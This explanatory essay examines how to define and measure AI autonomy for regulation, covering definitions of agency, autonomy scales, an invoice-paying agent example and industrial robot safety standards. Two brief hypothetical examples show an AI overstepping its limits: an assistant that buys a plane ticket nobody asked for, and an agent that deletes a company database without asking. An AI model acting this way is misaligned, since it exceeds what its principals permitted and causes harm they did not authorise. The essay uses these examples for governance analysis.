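# How to define and measure the autonomy of AI systems for governance

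## Why rules on AI need a measure of autonomy

The autonomy of an AI system is the degree to which it acts without human direction or intervention. A program that picks a flight and pays for it with its owner's card is more autonomous than one that suggests a flight and leaves the booking to its owner. Lawmakers, standards bodies and companies increasingly impose duties that depend on how autonomous a system is. They may require tests before a highly autonomous system goes on sale, require a person's approval before it takes certain steps, or settle in advance who pays when it causes damage. To apply such rules, someone must be able to tell how autonomous a given system is. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compared seven influential definitions of AI agents and found that all of them include autonomy, but that the field has no standard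 way to classify or measure degrees of it.

### Automation, autonomy and agency

Autonomy differs from automation, although "automatic" and "autonomous" are near synonyms in everyday speech. A standing order at a bank pays the rent every month without anyone touching it, but it is purely automatic because a person chose the payee, amount and date beforehand. A system has some autonomy when it makes some such choices itself, and it has more as people direct or check fewer of them.

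Standards bodies draw the line between automated and autonomous systems in different places. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) reserves autonomy for a system that can change its own goal or intended field of use without outside control. A system that merely runs without human intervention under specified conditions is automated. By that definition, a car that drives itself across a city is highly automated but not autonomous if it cannot change the task that people gave it. For ships, ISO (2022) requires only that designers have built and verified the automation to run without human assistance under certain conditions. BSI (2024), the British standards body, treats autonomy in its aviation vocabulary as a scale of human oversight and control. Under the EU's new machinery rules, mobile machinery counts as autonomous when its essential safety functions work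 without an operator's permanent interaction. The German research institute bidt objects in its glossary entry *autonomous systems* that a machine whose safety function failed would then cease to be autonomous, when intuitively it has only ceased to be safe.

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by acting on an environment, though scholars dispute whether it requires intentions. It can vary independently of autonomy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do. One agent may search and read any file on its own initiative but be unable to change any. Another may edit files and browse the web, but only with a person's approval at each step, so it has a larger action-space but less autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency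 in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that rules closing off certain data or systems limit what an agent can reach, while rules reserving certain decisions for people limit its autonomy.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools or machinery, rather than only producing text or predictions. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. The model, usually a large language model, can only produce text by itself. The scaffolding, which engineers also call the harness, sends the model its instructions and the current state of the task, then reads the reply. If the reply contains a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool, which might look up a record,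 edit a file or order a bank transfer. It then passes the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this loop as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome, repeated until the task is done or something stops it.

A line in the harness can stop an agent by making it wait for a person. So whoever configures the harness can change the agent's independence in an afternoon, without changing the model.

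### One agent under three arrangements

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to pay the 400 invoices it receives each month. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order, checks the supplier's bank details and prepares the transfer. At first it only drafts payments, and a clerk approves every one. After some months the firm lets it pay sums under €1,000 without approval and send the larger ones to the clerk. Later it pays everything, and nobody checks the payments unless a supplier complains. The model stays the same throughout, as does its result on a trial set, where it handles 96 of 100 invoices correctly without help.

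| Arrangement | Autonomy in capability | Permitted autonomy | Autonomy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts payments for approval | 96 of 100 trial invoices | Drafting only | 0 of 400 payments go out without a person |
| Pays small sums alone | 96 of 100 trial invoices | Payments under €1,000 | 340 of 400 |
| Pays everything unsupervised | 96 of 100 trial invoices | All payments | 400 of 400 |

Autonomy in capability is what a system can complete without human help in tests. Permitted autonomy is the most independence that the provider (the party that develops and supplies the system) or the deployer (the party that puts it to use, here the firm) allows it. Autonomy in use is how far the deployed system actually acts without human direction. Permitted autonomy is the part of autonomy in use that people set in advance.

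*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, notes that an employee may be fully able to do a task and still need approval first. It applies the same distinction to AI agents. An agent's capability sets only the upper limit on what it may do alone. Reviewers then decide what to permit by weighing the possible damage, whether it can be undone, and who is accountable for it. A weaker system can therefore be allowed more autonomy than a stronger one if its field is narrow enough.

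Assessments of agents often conflate autonomy with capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, as independence from the user's involvement, from capability, as performance on benchmarks. But it adds that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Such an evaluation would give the invoice agent a score of 96 all three times.

An agent's autonomy in use can also differ from the autonomy it is permitted. A clerk who must approve every payment an agent drafts may approve 400 in half an hour without opening one, which in effect leaves the decisions to the agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) identifies a clear risk that people who review an AI's suggestions will at some point stop exercising judgment and rubber-stamp them. IMDA recommends that organisations track how often reviewers overrule an agent and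 how long they take to respond, which would at least reveal approvals as fast as this clerk's. An agent can also have less autonomy in use than it is permitted, as when a nervous clerk keeps checking every payment long after the firm has stopped asking for it.

### What rules use autonomy for

One use of the concept of autonomy is to define which systems a rule covers. California's AB 316, a 2025 law on liability for harm from AI, defines artificial intelligence in part as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" (*California AB 316*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws). The definition sets no minimum level, so it can cover both a simple chatbot and an agent with a bank account. NIST's inquiry into the security of agents was narrower. It covered only systems whose actions make persistent changes outside themselves, and excluded chatbots "not orchestrated to act autonomously".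 The right scope depends on the rule's purpose. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a definition over-inclusive when it includes cases that do not need regulating, given the rule's objective, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. A law on payments made without human approval would not cover the invoice agent while it only drafts payments for a clerk to approve, but would cover it once payments no longer need the clerk's approval, even if the model is unchanged.

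Once a rule covers an AI system, regulators can use the system's autonomy to help decide how strict the requirements should be. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, regulators will apply the same standards to very different agents, and so either burden harmless ones needlessly or leave dangerous ones with too little oversight. Autonomy is not enough on its own, however. In IMDA's list of risk factors, it affects how likely something is to go wrong, because an agent with more freedom is less predictable. The severity of the result depends mainly on other factors, such as whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

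The invoice agent gives a rough idea of how these combine. If it mishandles 4 invoices in 100 at work, as it does in the trial, it will mishandle 16 a month. A careful clerk who approves every draft will correct all 16 before payment. If the agent can pay invoices of up to €1,000 alone, about 14 of the 16 will go out unseen, assuming errors fall evenly, but none of those can cost more than €1,000. With no supervision, all 16 will go out, including the large ones. A graded rule might require nothing special while the clerk approves every draft, a monthly audit once the agent pays small sums alone, and considerably more before the firm removes the limit.

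The concept of autonomy is hardest to use when assigning responsibility after something has gone wrong. Regulation normally holds people responsible for what they control, and Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous AI breaks the link between control and responsibility. When a firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers, the firm keeps what they call goal autonomy, because it alone decides that the suppliers should be paid. The agent has solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means, and its choices can surprise everyone. Employers also answer for employees who surprise them, but Reed and colleagues make two objections to this comparison. An AI's decisions do not follow the mental processes that make staff more or less predictable, and legal responsibility for agents or machines was never absolute, because it depends on which failures were foreseeable and what precautions people took.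 The knowledge needed to foresee failures is also divided among companies. The company that trained the model knows its typical failures but not how customers will use it, while the firm that uses it knows the use but may not know the failures. Other companies in between have often adapted the model and added risks of their own.

California's legislators faced the same difficulty. The committee analysis of the bill, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), warns that courts may struggle to apply liability rules built on foreseeability and blame to systems that behave unpredictably. The law, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest causation and foreseeability, and point to the fault of others.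 Autonomy is therefore no excuse in itself, but how much of it a firm allowed presumably still affects whether the firm should have foreseen the harm.

### What a usable measure must offer

People outside the laboratory need a measure of autonomy they can use to decide which systems a rule covers, how strict its duties should be and who is responsible. Such a measure seems to need five properties: assessors can observe what it measures, different assessors reach the same answer, it is hard to game, it tracks harm, and a regulator or court can hold someone to it. Several of these have a precedent in the debate over training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, which regulators have used to select models for closer scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends that metric on the grounds that it tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent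 and can be verified by outsiders.

Observation comes first because an inspector cannot check compliance with a rule that depends on a system's hidden properties. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues for legal definitions in which every element corresponds to an observable or documentable feature, so that authorities and courts can apply them without deep technical expertise. Zheng and colleagues also want levels of autonomy to rest on externally observable behaviour, because levels that depend on particular models or benchmarks go out of date with them. In the invoice case, an inspector can easily observe the payment log but can observe the clerk's attention only through traces such as the time between approvals.

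Two assessors may disagree even when they use the same log. Suppose the 340 small invoices average €250 and the 60 large ones €9,000. Once the agent may pay small sums, an assessor who counts payments will report that it acts alone 85% of the time, while one who counts money will report about 14%. Both figures are correct, so a rule that uses the term "mostly autonomous" without naming the unit will lead to two verdicts on the same firm. Schuett's requirement that a definition be precise, so that one can determine clearly whether a case falls under it, is aimed at this kind of problem.

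The limit could also be gamed by splitting a supplier's €1,800 bill into two payments of €900, each below the limit. Heim and Koessler think compute is hard to game because a developer who trains with less of it will generally get a less capable, and hence less risky, model, so evading the threshold largely achieves its purpose. Splitting a bill, by contrast, evades the limit without reducing the amount spent.

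The link to harm is probably the hardest of the five to satisfy, because it tends to conflict with ease of observation. An unsupervised agent that sorts invoices into folders is as independent as an unsupervised agent that pays them, but it can do far less damage. A measure could account for this by including the sums at stake or the chance of reversing a payment, but each addition gives assessors more to estimate. Heim and Koessler faced the same trade-off. They concede that risk estimates and capability tests are better proxies for risk than compute, but much harder to carry out.

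Finally, someone has to be accountable for the figure. Reed and colleagues draw on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only where the same party has both the knowledge and the ability to control. The provider can answer for the 96 trial invoices and the firm for the €1,000 limit, but it is harder to say who should answer for the clerk's inattention. The ISO/SAE (2021) driving-automation standard handles a similar case by defining a person's role by the system's design, not by how the person behaves, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. By that logic, a clerk who approves 400 drafts without reading them is still the approver, though a court might well ask who expected one clerk to read them all.

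## Competing definitions of agency and autonomy

Assessors need to mean the same thing by agency and autonomy to reach the same answer about a system, but researchers have never settled on one meaning for either word. Three examples show how far the definitions diverge. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room has warmed up. A chatbot answers typed questions in text and has no tools. A coding agent takes a bug report, reads the program's files, edits them and runs the tests, repeating these steps until the tests pass.

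### Definitions from computer science

The broadest definition in common use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. All three examples qualify. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) points out that every program is an agent under this definition if taking input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Russell and Norvig intended the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a boundary between agents and non-agents. They remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display a 4, but that this would hardly help anyone understand it. This is reasonable in a textbook, but a lawyer needs a boundary to decide whether a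 statute applies.

Franklin and Graesser proposed a narrower definition, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and thereby affects what it will sense later. That agenda can include goals that a designer built in. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally change the data it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects mistakes while a person types might pass. A thermostat passes because the heat it releases changes the temperature it will read, and Franklin and Graesser concede that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". A coding agent passes easily because each edit changes the test results it reads next. A chatbot is harder to classify because its answers influence what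 the user types next, but it does nothing between messages.

Michael Wooldridge's 1999 definition describes agents as computer systems capable of autonomous action in some environment in order to meet their design objectives. This includes thermostats, which the lecture slides for his textbook, *Intelligent Agents*, list among "trivial (non-interesting)" agents. A later version of the course, Payne's *Intelligent Agents* (2013), refers to "delegated objectives" instead of design objectives. The difference matters to a regulator because design objectives come from the provider and delegated ones from whoever hands over the task. A coding agent has both, and they can conflict, for instance when a user asks for a program that the provider trained the agent not to write.

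*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, characterises agentic systems by their ability to take actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance". This excludes the thermostat, because an engineer specified everything it does, but not the coding agent, since nobody specified which files it would open. The paper illustrates the risk of unspecified behaviour with a hypothetical assistant that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Shavit and colleagues saw no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4, so they treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It increases with the complexity of a system's goals and environments, its ability to adapt to the unexpected, and how reliably it works under limited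 supervision.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, also decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between;
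- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its makers had built it for a quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time.

Chan and colleagues illustrate differences in agency with a literature review. A person using a search engine must type the queries, pick the papers and write the text, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. They chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, and they insist that it does not shift responsibility from people to machines.

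In this scheme, autonomy corresponds mostly to directness of impact, so a machine can have a great deal of autonomy and hardly any agency. Chan and colleagues think many factory robots "are autonomous but do not have agency", because they work without people, but only inside the factory and only on the product in front of them.

Even that verdict depends on the definition of autonomy. Chan and colleagues quote the roboticist George Bekey, who defines autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator for an extended period. They also quote a later edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which says an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own perception and learning. A robot that has repeated the same pre-programmed weld for ten years is highly autonomous by Bekey's definition but barely autonomous by Russell and Norvig's.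 A law requiring extra care with "autonomous" machines would therefore cover the robot only if it used Bekey's definition.

### Philosophical accounts

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. On the view associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson, an agent must act intentionally, from mental states such as beliefs and desires. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of someone who reaches for a cup because they want coffee and believe there is some in it. A thermostat has no such desire or belief. Whether a coding agent has them depends on what beliefs and desires are, and a log of its actions cannot settle that question. Other philosophers think the condition is too strict even for people, who can catch a falling object before forming any intention to do so.

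Harry Frankfurt distinguished beings that only have desires from beings that also evaluate them. A dog eats when it is hungry, but a person can notice that they eat when anxious and resolve to stop. The coding agent can review and abandon its plan, which looks similar from outside. But it checks the plan against a goal that someone else supplied, and Frankfurt was interested in whether a being endorses the goal itself.

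Immanuel Kant's notion of autonomy is stricter still. He held that a will is autonomous when it obeys only a law it gives itself through reason, and not when it takes its law from elsewhere, even from its own appetites. By this standard, an agent that works all night on its user's bug report is close to the opposite of autonomous. ISO/IEC's requirement that an autonomous system be able to change its own goal faintly resembles Kant's view, although Kant was concerned with moral law and not a robot's field of use.

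Daniel Dennett's account is the easiest of the four to apply to machines, because it depends on how best to predict a system's behaviour and leaves open what goes on inside. One can predict a system from its physical make-up, from what its designers built it to do, or by treating it as something with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. A thermostat's design completely explains its behaviour, so attributing desires to it adds little. Nobody can predict a coding agent's next edit by inspecting billions of parameters, but an engineer who assumes the agent is trying to make a failing test pass will often predict the edit correctly.

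The table compares the accounts. Franklin and Graesser explicitly classify the thermostat, as do Wooldridge's slides. The other classifications are inferred from each account's wording.

| Account | Thermostat | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig: senses and acts | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Franklin and Graesser: own agenda over time | Agent | Doubtful | Agent |
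| Wooldridge: meets design objectives | Trivial agent | Arguable | Agent |
| Shavit and colleagues: unscripted pursuit of goals | Hardly at all | Low degree | High degree |
| Chan and colleagues: four characteristics | Very low degree | Low degree | High degree |
| Davidson: intentional action | No | Only with beliefs and desires | Only with beliefs and desires |
| Frankfurt: reflection on own desires | No | Probably not | Probably not |
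| Kant: self-legislation | No | No | No |
| Dennett: best predicted as an agent | Little gained | Something gained | Much gained |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deliberately leave human-like mental states out of their definition. They argue that a robot can cross a room and do complex work there without having beliefs like a person's. Regulators have another reason to leave mental states out, because an inspector can observe what a system did but not whether it meant to.

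### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Dennett's account has the awkward consequence that how much someone gains by treating a system as an agent depends partly on what else that person knows about it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that every measurement of agency holds only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices that the system does not dictate. The paper starts from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. Abel and colleagues argue that each of these four conditions requires a choice by the observer.

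The boundary between an agent and its environment can be drawn in more than one place. Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, one could draw a coding agent's boundary around the model, which only produces text, or around the model and its harness, which together edit files. The source of an action can also be open to interpretation. A bird that flaps its wings starts its own movement, whereas a wall that collapses under a wrecking ball does not. In formal causal models, however, whether a system counts as the source of its action can depend on which variables the modeller includes.

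Goals are harder still to identify, because every system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have that as its goal, and a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. Abel and colleagues connect this to a known result about inferring goals from behaviour. If a reward function gives zero for every action in every situation, all behaviour earns the same total, so anything the system does is optimal and consistent with that reward. Observers therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone which reward a system pursues. They can add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals, but their answer then depends on the principle they chose.

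Adaptation raises the same difficulty. The coding agent looks adaptive because it changes course when a test fails. But its parameters stay fixed while it works, and apart from some deliberate randomness it would respond the same way to identical input, so a stricter observer could say it follows a fixed rule.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a matter of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It instead proposes sorting systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, with only those in the highest class having genuine agency.

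The objection matters less for law than it might for science. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the police can measure it easily because everyone has agreed to measure it relative to the road. A rule for coding agents could likewise define the system as the model plus its harness, and its goal as the task in the user's instruction, which would leave assessors far less to disagree about. If Abel and colleagues are right, though, no one will ever be able to measure a system's agency without such stipulations. If the rule makes none, a provider can choose the frame that suits it, perhaps by reporting on the model alone. Their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof, and it leaves open how to choose between frames. Regulators can base that choice partly on the rule's purpose. If a law concerns damage to customers' files, for example, they have little reason to define the system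 as the model alone, because the model cannot alter a file by itself.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI agents by four properties that can vary separately, each on a scale from 0 to 5: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale adapts the levels engineers use for driving automation, and grades how far a system can act without its principal, the person or group that directs it. At A.0 the system acts only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it carries out a single automated task, and the principal directly oversees the rest. At A.2 it handles a range of tasks while the principal stays engaged and ready to take over. At A.3 it does most of the work alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others. At A.5 it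 needs no oversight or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think this level is undesirable unless the system is wholly contained, robustly aligned and very limited in what it can do.

The scale does not specify which tasks "all tasks" refers to. A thermostat performs all of its own tasks without supervision, so on a literal reading it belongs at A.5.

Efficacy is a system's power to affect its environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive it from how much the system can change its environment and how consequential that environment is. A simulated environment is a closed space that people can often reset. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, the system handles material objects directly.

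| Environment | No impact (observes only) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A system that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. Otherwise, constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact score 1, 2 and 3, with 1 added for a mediated environment and 2 for a physical one. The scoring therefore gives a step towards the physical world the same weight as a step up in impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the values as heuristics and accept that the weights may need adjusting. A more serious problem is that some software actions fit none of the three environments well. An agent that deletes a company's database without asking anyone, for example, has neither acted through people nor handled a material object.

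The other two scales, goal complexity and generality, are more intuitive. Goal complexity runs from systems that pursue one goal fairly directly (GC.1), through those that must break goals into subgoals (GC.3), to those that generate their own goals without limit (GC.5). As a rough proxy for it, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest comparing the number of steps in a system's plan with the number people need for a similar task. Generality runs from mastery of one task (G.1) to the whole range of human cognitive work (G.5). They then profile four systems, including two language models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

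| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo vehicle | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the autonomy of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, at A.3 because it chooses its moves without human oversight but relies on people to start and end its games, deal with technical faults and handle the tournament rules. Its efficacy is only E.1 because it can change only the position in a simulated game. Its goal complexity is GC.2 because it pursues a single aim, winning, through a long sequence of moves, even though Go has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe. Its generality is G.1 because it can only play Go.

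A Waymo self-driving car reaches A.4 because it picks its route and responds to obstacles without human control, although it may request human help in unusual cases. It reaches E.4 because it moves through real traffic, where its actions are hard or impossible to reverse. It reaches GC.4 because it has to balance safety, speed and passenger comfort while planning a route and obeying traffic law, but only G.2 because all of this belongs to the single domain of driving.

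AlphaGo and Waymo are one step apart in autonomy and three steps apart in efficacy. A rule based on autonomy alone would treat them almost alike, even though a Waymo car can kill a pedestrian and AlphaGo can only lose a game. This comparison is probably the best argument for using a profile. It also shows how much judgment it takes to assign levels. AlphaGo takes no human input on any critical decision during a game, so it arguably meets the definition of A.4, full independence in certain circumstances. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place it lower because people manage the event around the game. But people also maintain Waymo's cars and help them remotely. Whether such support counts against a system's autonomy depends on where one draws the system's boundary, as Abel and colleagues would expect.

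Profiles also go out of date, because new tools, memory or a new deployment can shift several scores at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend regularly reappraising the profile for each deployment. They leave open the question of when a modified agent has become a different one.

### The 2026 compendium

*Defining AI Agents*, the September 2026 compendium by Mia Lassiter and Brinnae Bent of Duke University, collects definitions, metrics and benchmarks from across the field. It finds that even the leading companies emphasise different things. OpenAI defines agents by their results, as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic defines them by their process, as systems in which a language model directs its own steps and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent sort the material under five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy,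 goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which is consistency of memory, context and intent over time. Only autonomy and goal-directed behaviour clearly match dimensions on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's list. The compendium treats generality as one component of learning and has no separate scale for efficacy.

The compendium presents four competing scales of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade what the system can do alone. Morris and colleagues grade the AI's role, from tool to agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades the role left to the user and treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. The OECD's scale, which has four levels where the others have five, grades whether a person must approve an action or can only stop it. The compendium offers no conversion between the scales, so "level 3" means little without the name of the scale.

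Numerical metrics are plentiful for nearly everything else, from how consistently an agent repeats a task to how well it chooses tools. The closest thing to a direct measure of autonomy in use appears in a list of safety metrics. It is the human intervention rate, which one can calculate per task or per step:

- interventions per task = tasks in which a person stepped in ÷ all tasks
- interventions per step = all interventions ÷ all steps

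Suppose two agents each complete ten tasks of 50 steps. A supervisor corrects the first agent five times in a single task, and the second once in each of five tasks. Both have an intervention rate of 1% per step, but the supervisor intervened in 10% of the first agent's tasks and 50% of the second's. Neither rate shows whether the supervisor intervened because the agent needed help or because company policy required it.

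The compendium also describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which is meant to measure intention without settling Davidson's question. Chiappetta and Mahari derived the test from American case law and philosophical texts. It scores a system's behaviour from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. On volition, a system that acts only when prompted scores 0, and one that launches multi-step plans independently scores 3. Courts already infer a person's intent largely from conduct, so the approach has some precedent.

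Lassiter and Bent acknowledge that agent research generally lacks quantifiable metrics. Their example is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale, which depends on how many tasks an agent has mastered but does not define mastery. They suggest borrowing from behavioural research, which sets a required accuracy and the number of times a learner must reach it. This would help with generality, but it would not settle the thermostat's place on the autonomy scale, where the uncertainty is over which tasks to count.

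### The case against a single scale

Some researchers think no ordered scale of autonomy can work, however carefully it is defined. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that the word covers two different things: self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. These correspond roughly to autonomy in capability and permitted autonomy. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than their operators allowed. Because failure would have been so expensive, a large team of engineers managed them closely. The paper calls this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A single scale cannot represent either error, because each is a mismatch between self-sufficiency and self-directedness.

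Their objections to levels go further, and they cite a US Defense Science Board task force that had told the Pentagon to stop debating them. They argue that levels are not consistently ordered, because it is often unclear which of two actions is more autonomous, and because one machine can be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness. Levels also leave out context. A household thermostat works well by itself indoors but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica, and even a Navy SEAL, the usual example of an autonomous operator, depends on a team and on the wider mission. Levels also encourage designers to divide work between person and machine, when many of the hard problems concern how the two work together, and they give engineers little help in building anything.

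Regulators can reply that several of these objections concern levels as a guide to design, whereas they mainly need to know which duties apply to which system. Laws often use crude proxies. A minimum driving age is a poor measure of maturity, but everyone can apply it, and assessing each teenager's judgment would be slower, more expensive and easier to dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a similar case for gradations, suggesting that periodic review may be enough for an agent at A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it.

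The reply answers the complaints about design but not the objection about order. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not add up their four scores, but a legislator who wanted a single number might. AlphaGo would then get 7, ChatGPT-3.5 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 and the Waymo car 14. If generality counted double, Claude and Waymo would tie at 16, and if it counted triple, Claude would lead by 19 to 18. The ranking would depend on a weight that nobody has a principled way to choose, and companies near the threshold would lobby over it.

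A rule can be simple without ranking every system on a single scale. It could impose a duty on any system that reaches both A.3 and E.3. Among the four profiles, that would cover Claude with its tools and the Waymo car, but not AlphaGo, which affects only a game, or ChatGPT-3.5, which acts only through people. An inspector would check the two levels separately, without having to weight them. Given Bradshaw and colleagues' point about context, the rule would have to apply to a particular deployment rather than to a product. The inspector would also need definitions precise enough to determine whether AlphaGo belongs at A.3 or A.4.

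## How industrial robots are kept within limits

Factory robots have worked for decades without anyone steering them. Their safety rules barely mention autonomy and instead limit where a robot can move, how fast it can go and how hard it can push. Robots under these rules have bounded autonomy, which means they can act without a person as long as they stay within stated limits.

### What counts as a robot

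ISO 8373, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A machine with no autonomy is therefore not a robot. An arm that someone steers from the next room, for example, is a "robotic device". ISO suggests judging the degree of autonomy, for a particular application, by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people. It offers no scale, though it mentions that metrics exist for medical equipment.

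This use of the word is looser than the one in the ISO/IEC standard on AI terms, which reserves autonomy for systems that can change their own goal or field of use. A welding arm that locates each car body with a camera and adjusts its path has autonomy under the robot vocabulary but not under the AI standard. A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the 2021 definition. It also describes an "autonomous mode", in which a robot accomplishes its mission without direct human intervention, and gives the example of a service robot waiting for a command. A robot can therefore be in autonomous mode while standing still, so the term does not necessarily imply danger.

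A robot arm that fits car doors inside a fenced cell may run for twenty hours a day with nobody steering it, so its autonomy in use is almost total. It still gives a regulator little to worry about. A programmer fixed its task beforehand, and nobody is inside the fence while it runs, so a mistake may damage a door but is unlikely to injure anyone.

The draft vocabulary describes the arm's limits as a set of nested spaces. The maximum space is everything the moving parts, tool and workpiece could sweep through. The restricted space is the part of it that limiting devices let the arm reach, and the operational space is the part the task program uses. If the arm could reach 2.5 metres, a limiting device might hold it to 2 metres and the program might use only 1.6. An inspector can check all three figures without knowing how the arm chooses its movements.

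### Assessing the whole installation

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, which the standard classes as partly completed machinery. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the finished installation, including the tool on the end of the arm, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding equipment. The integrator, the company that assembles the installation, has to assess the risk of the whole.

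The assessment follows the usual order for machinery. The integrator sets out what the installation is for and who will be near it, identifies what could hurt them, and estimates how severe and how likely each injury is. The integrator should then remove hazards through design where possible, guard against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. Finally, the integrator checks that the protective measures work as intended.

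The same robot arm can need quite different protection in two factories, depending on what it holds. ISO contrasts a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The 2025 text avoids the popular term "collaborative robot" because, in ISO's view, only an application can be collaborative. A robot that is safe with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a blade. Jasmeet Singh, a manufacturing executive quoted by Manufacturing Dive, likewise says that sharp tools need their own safeguards however the seller describes the robot.

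*Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares three ways to automate fastening collars onto an aircraft fuselage. The first puts the robot behind a fence, the second uses fixed sensors to keep workers and the robot apart, and the third surrounds an autonomous robot with a safety zone that changes as it moves. The integrator would have to write a separate risk assessment for each.

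ISO 10218 can be this specific partly because its scope is narrow. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, and that allow only working adults near the robot. It does not cover military, medical or household robots.

### Fences and stops

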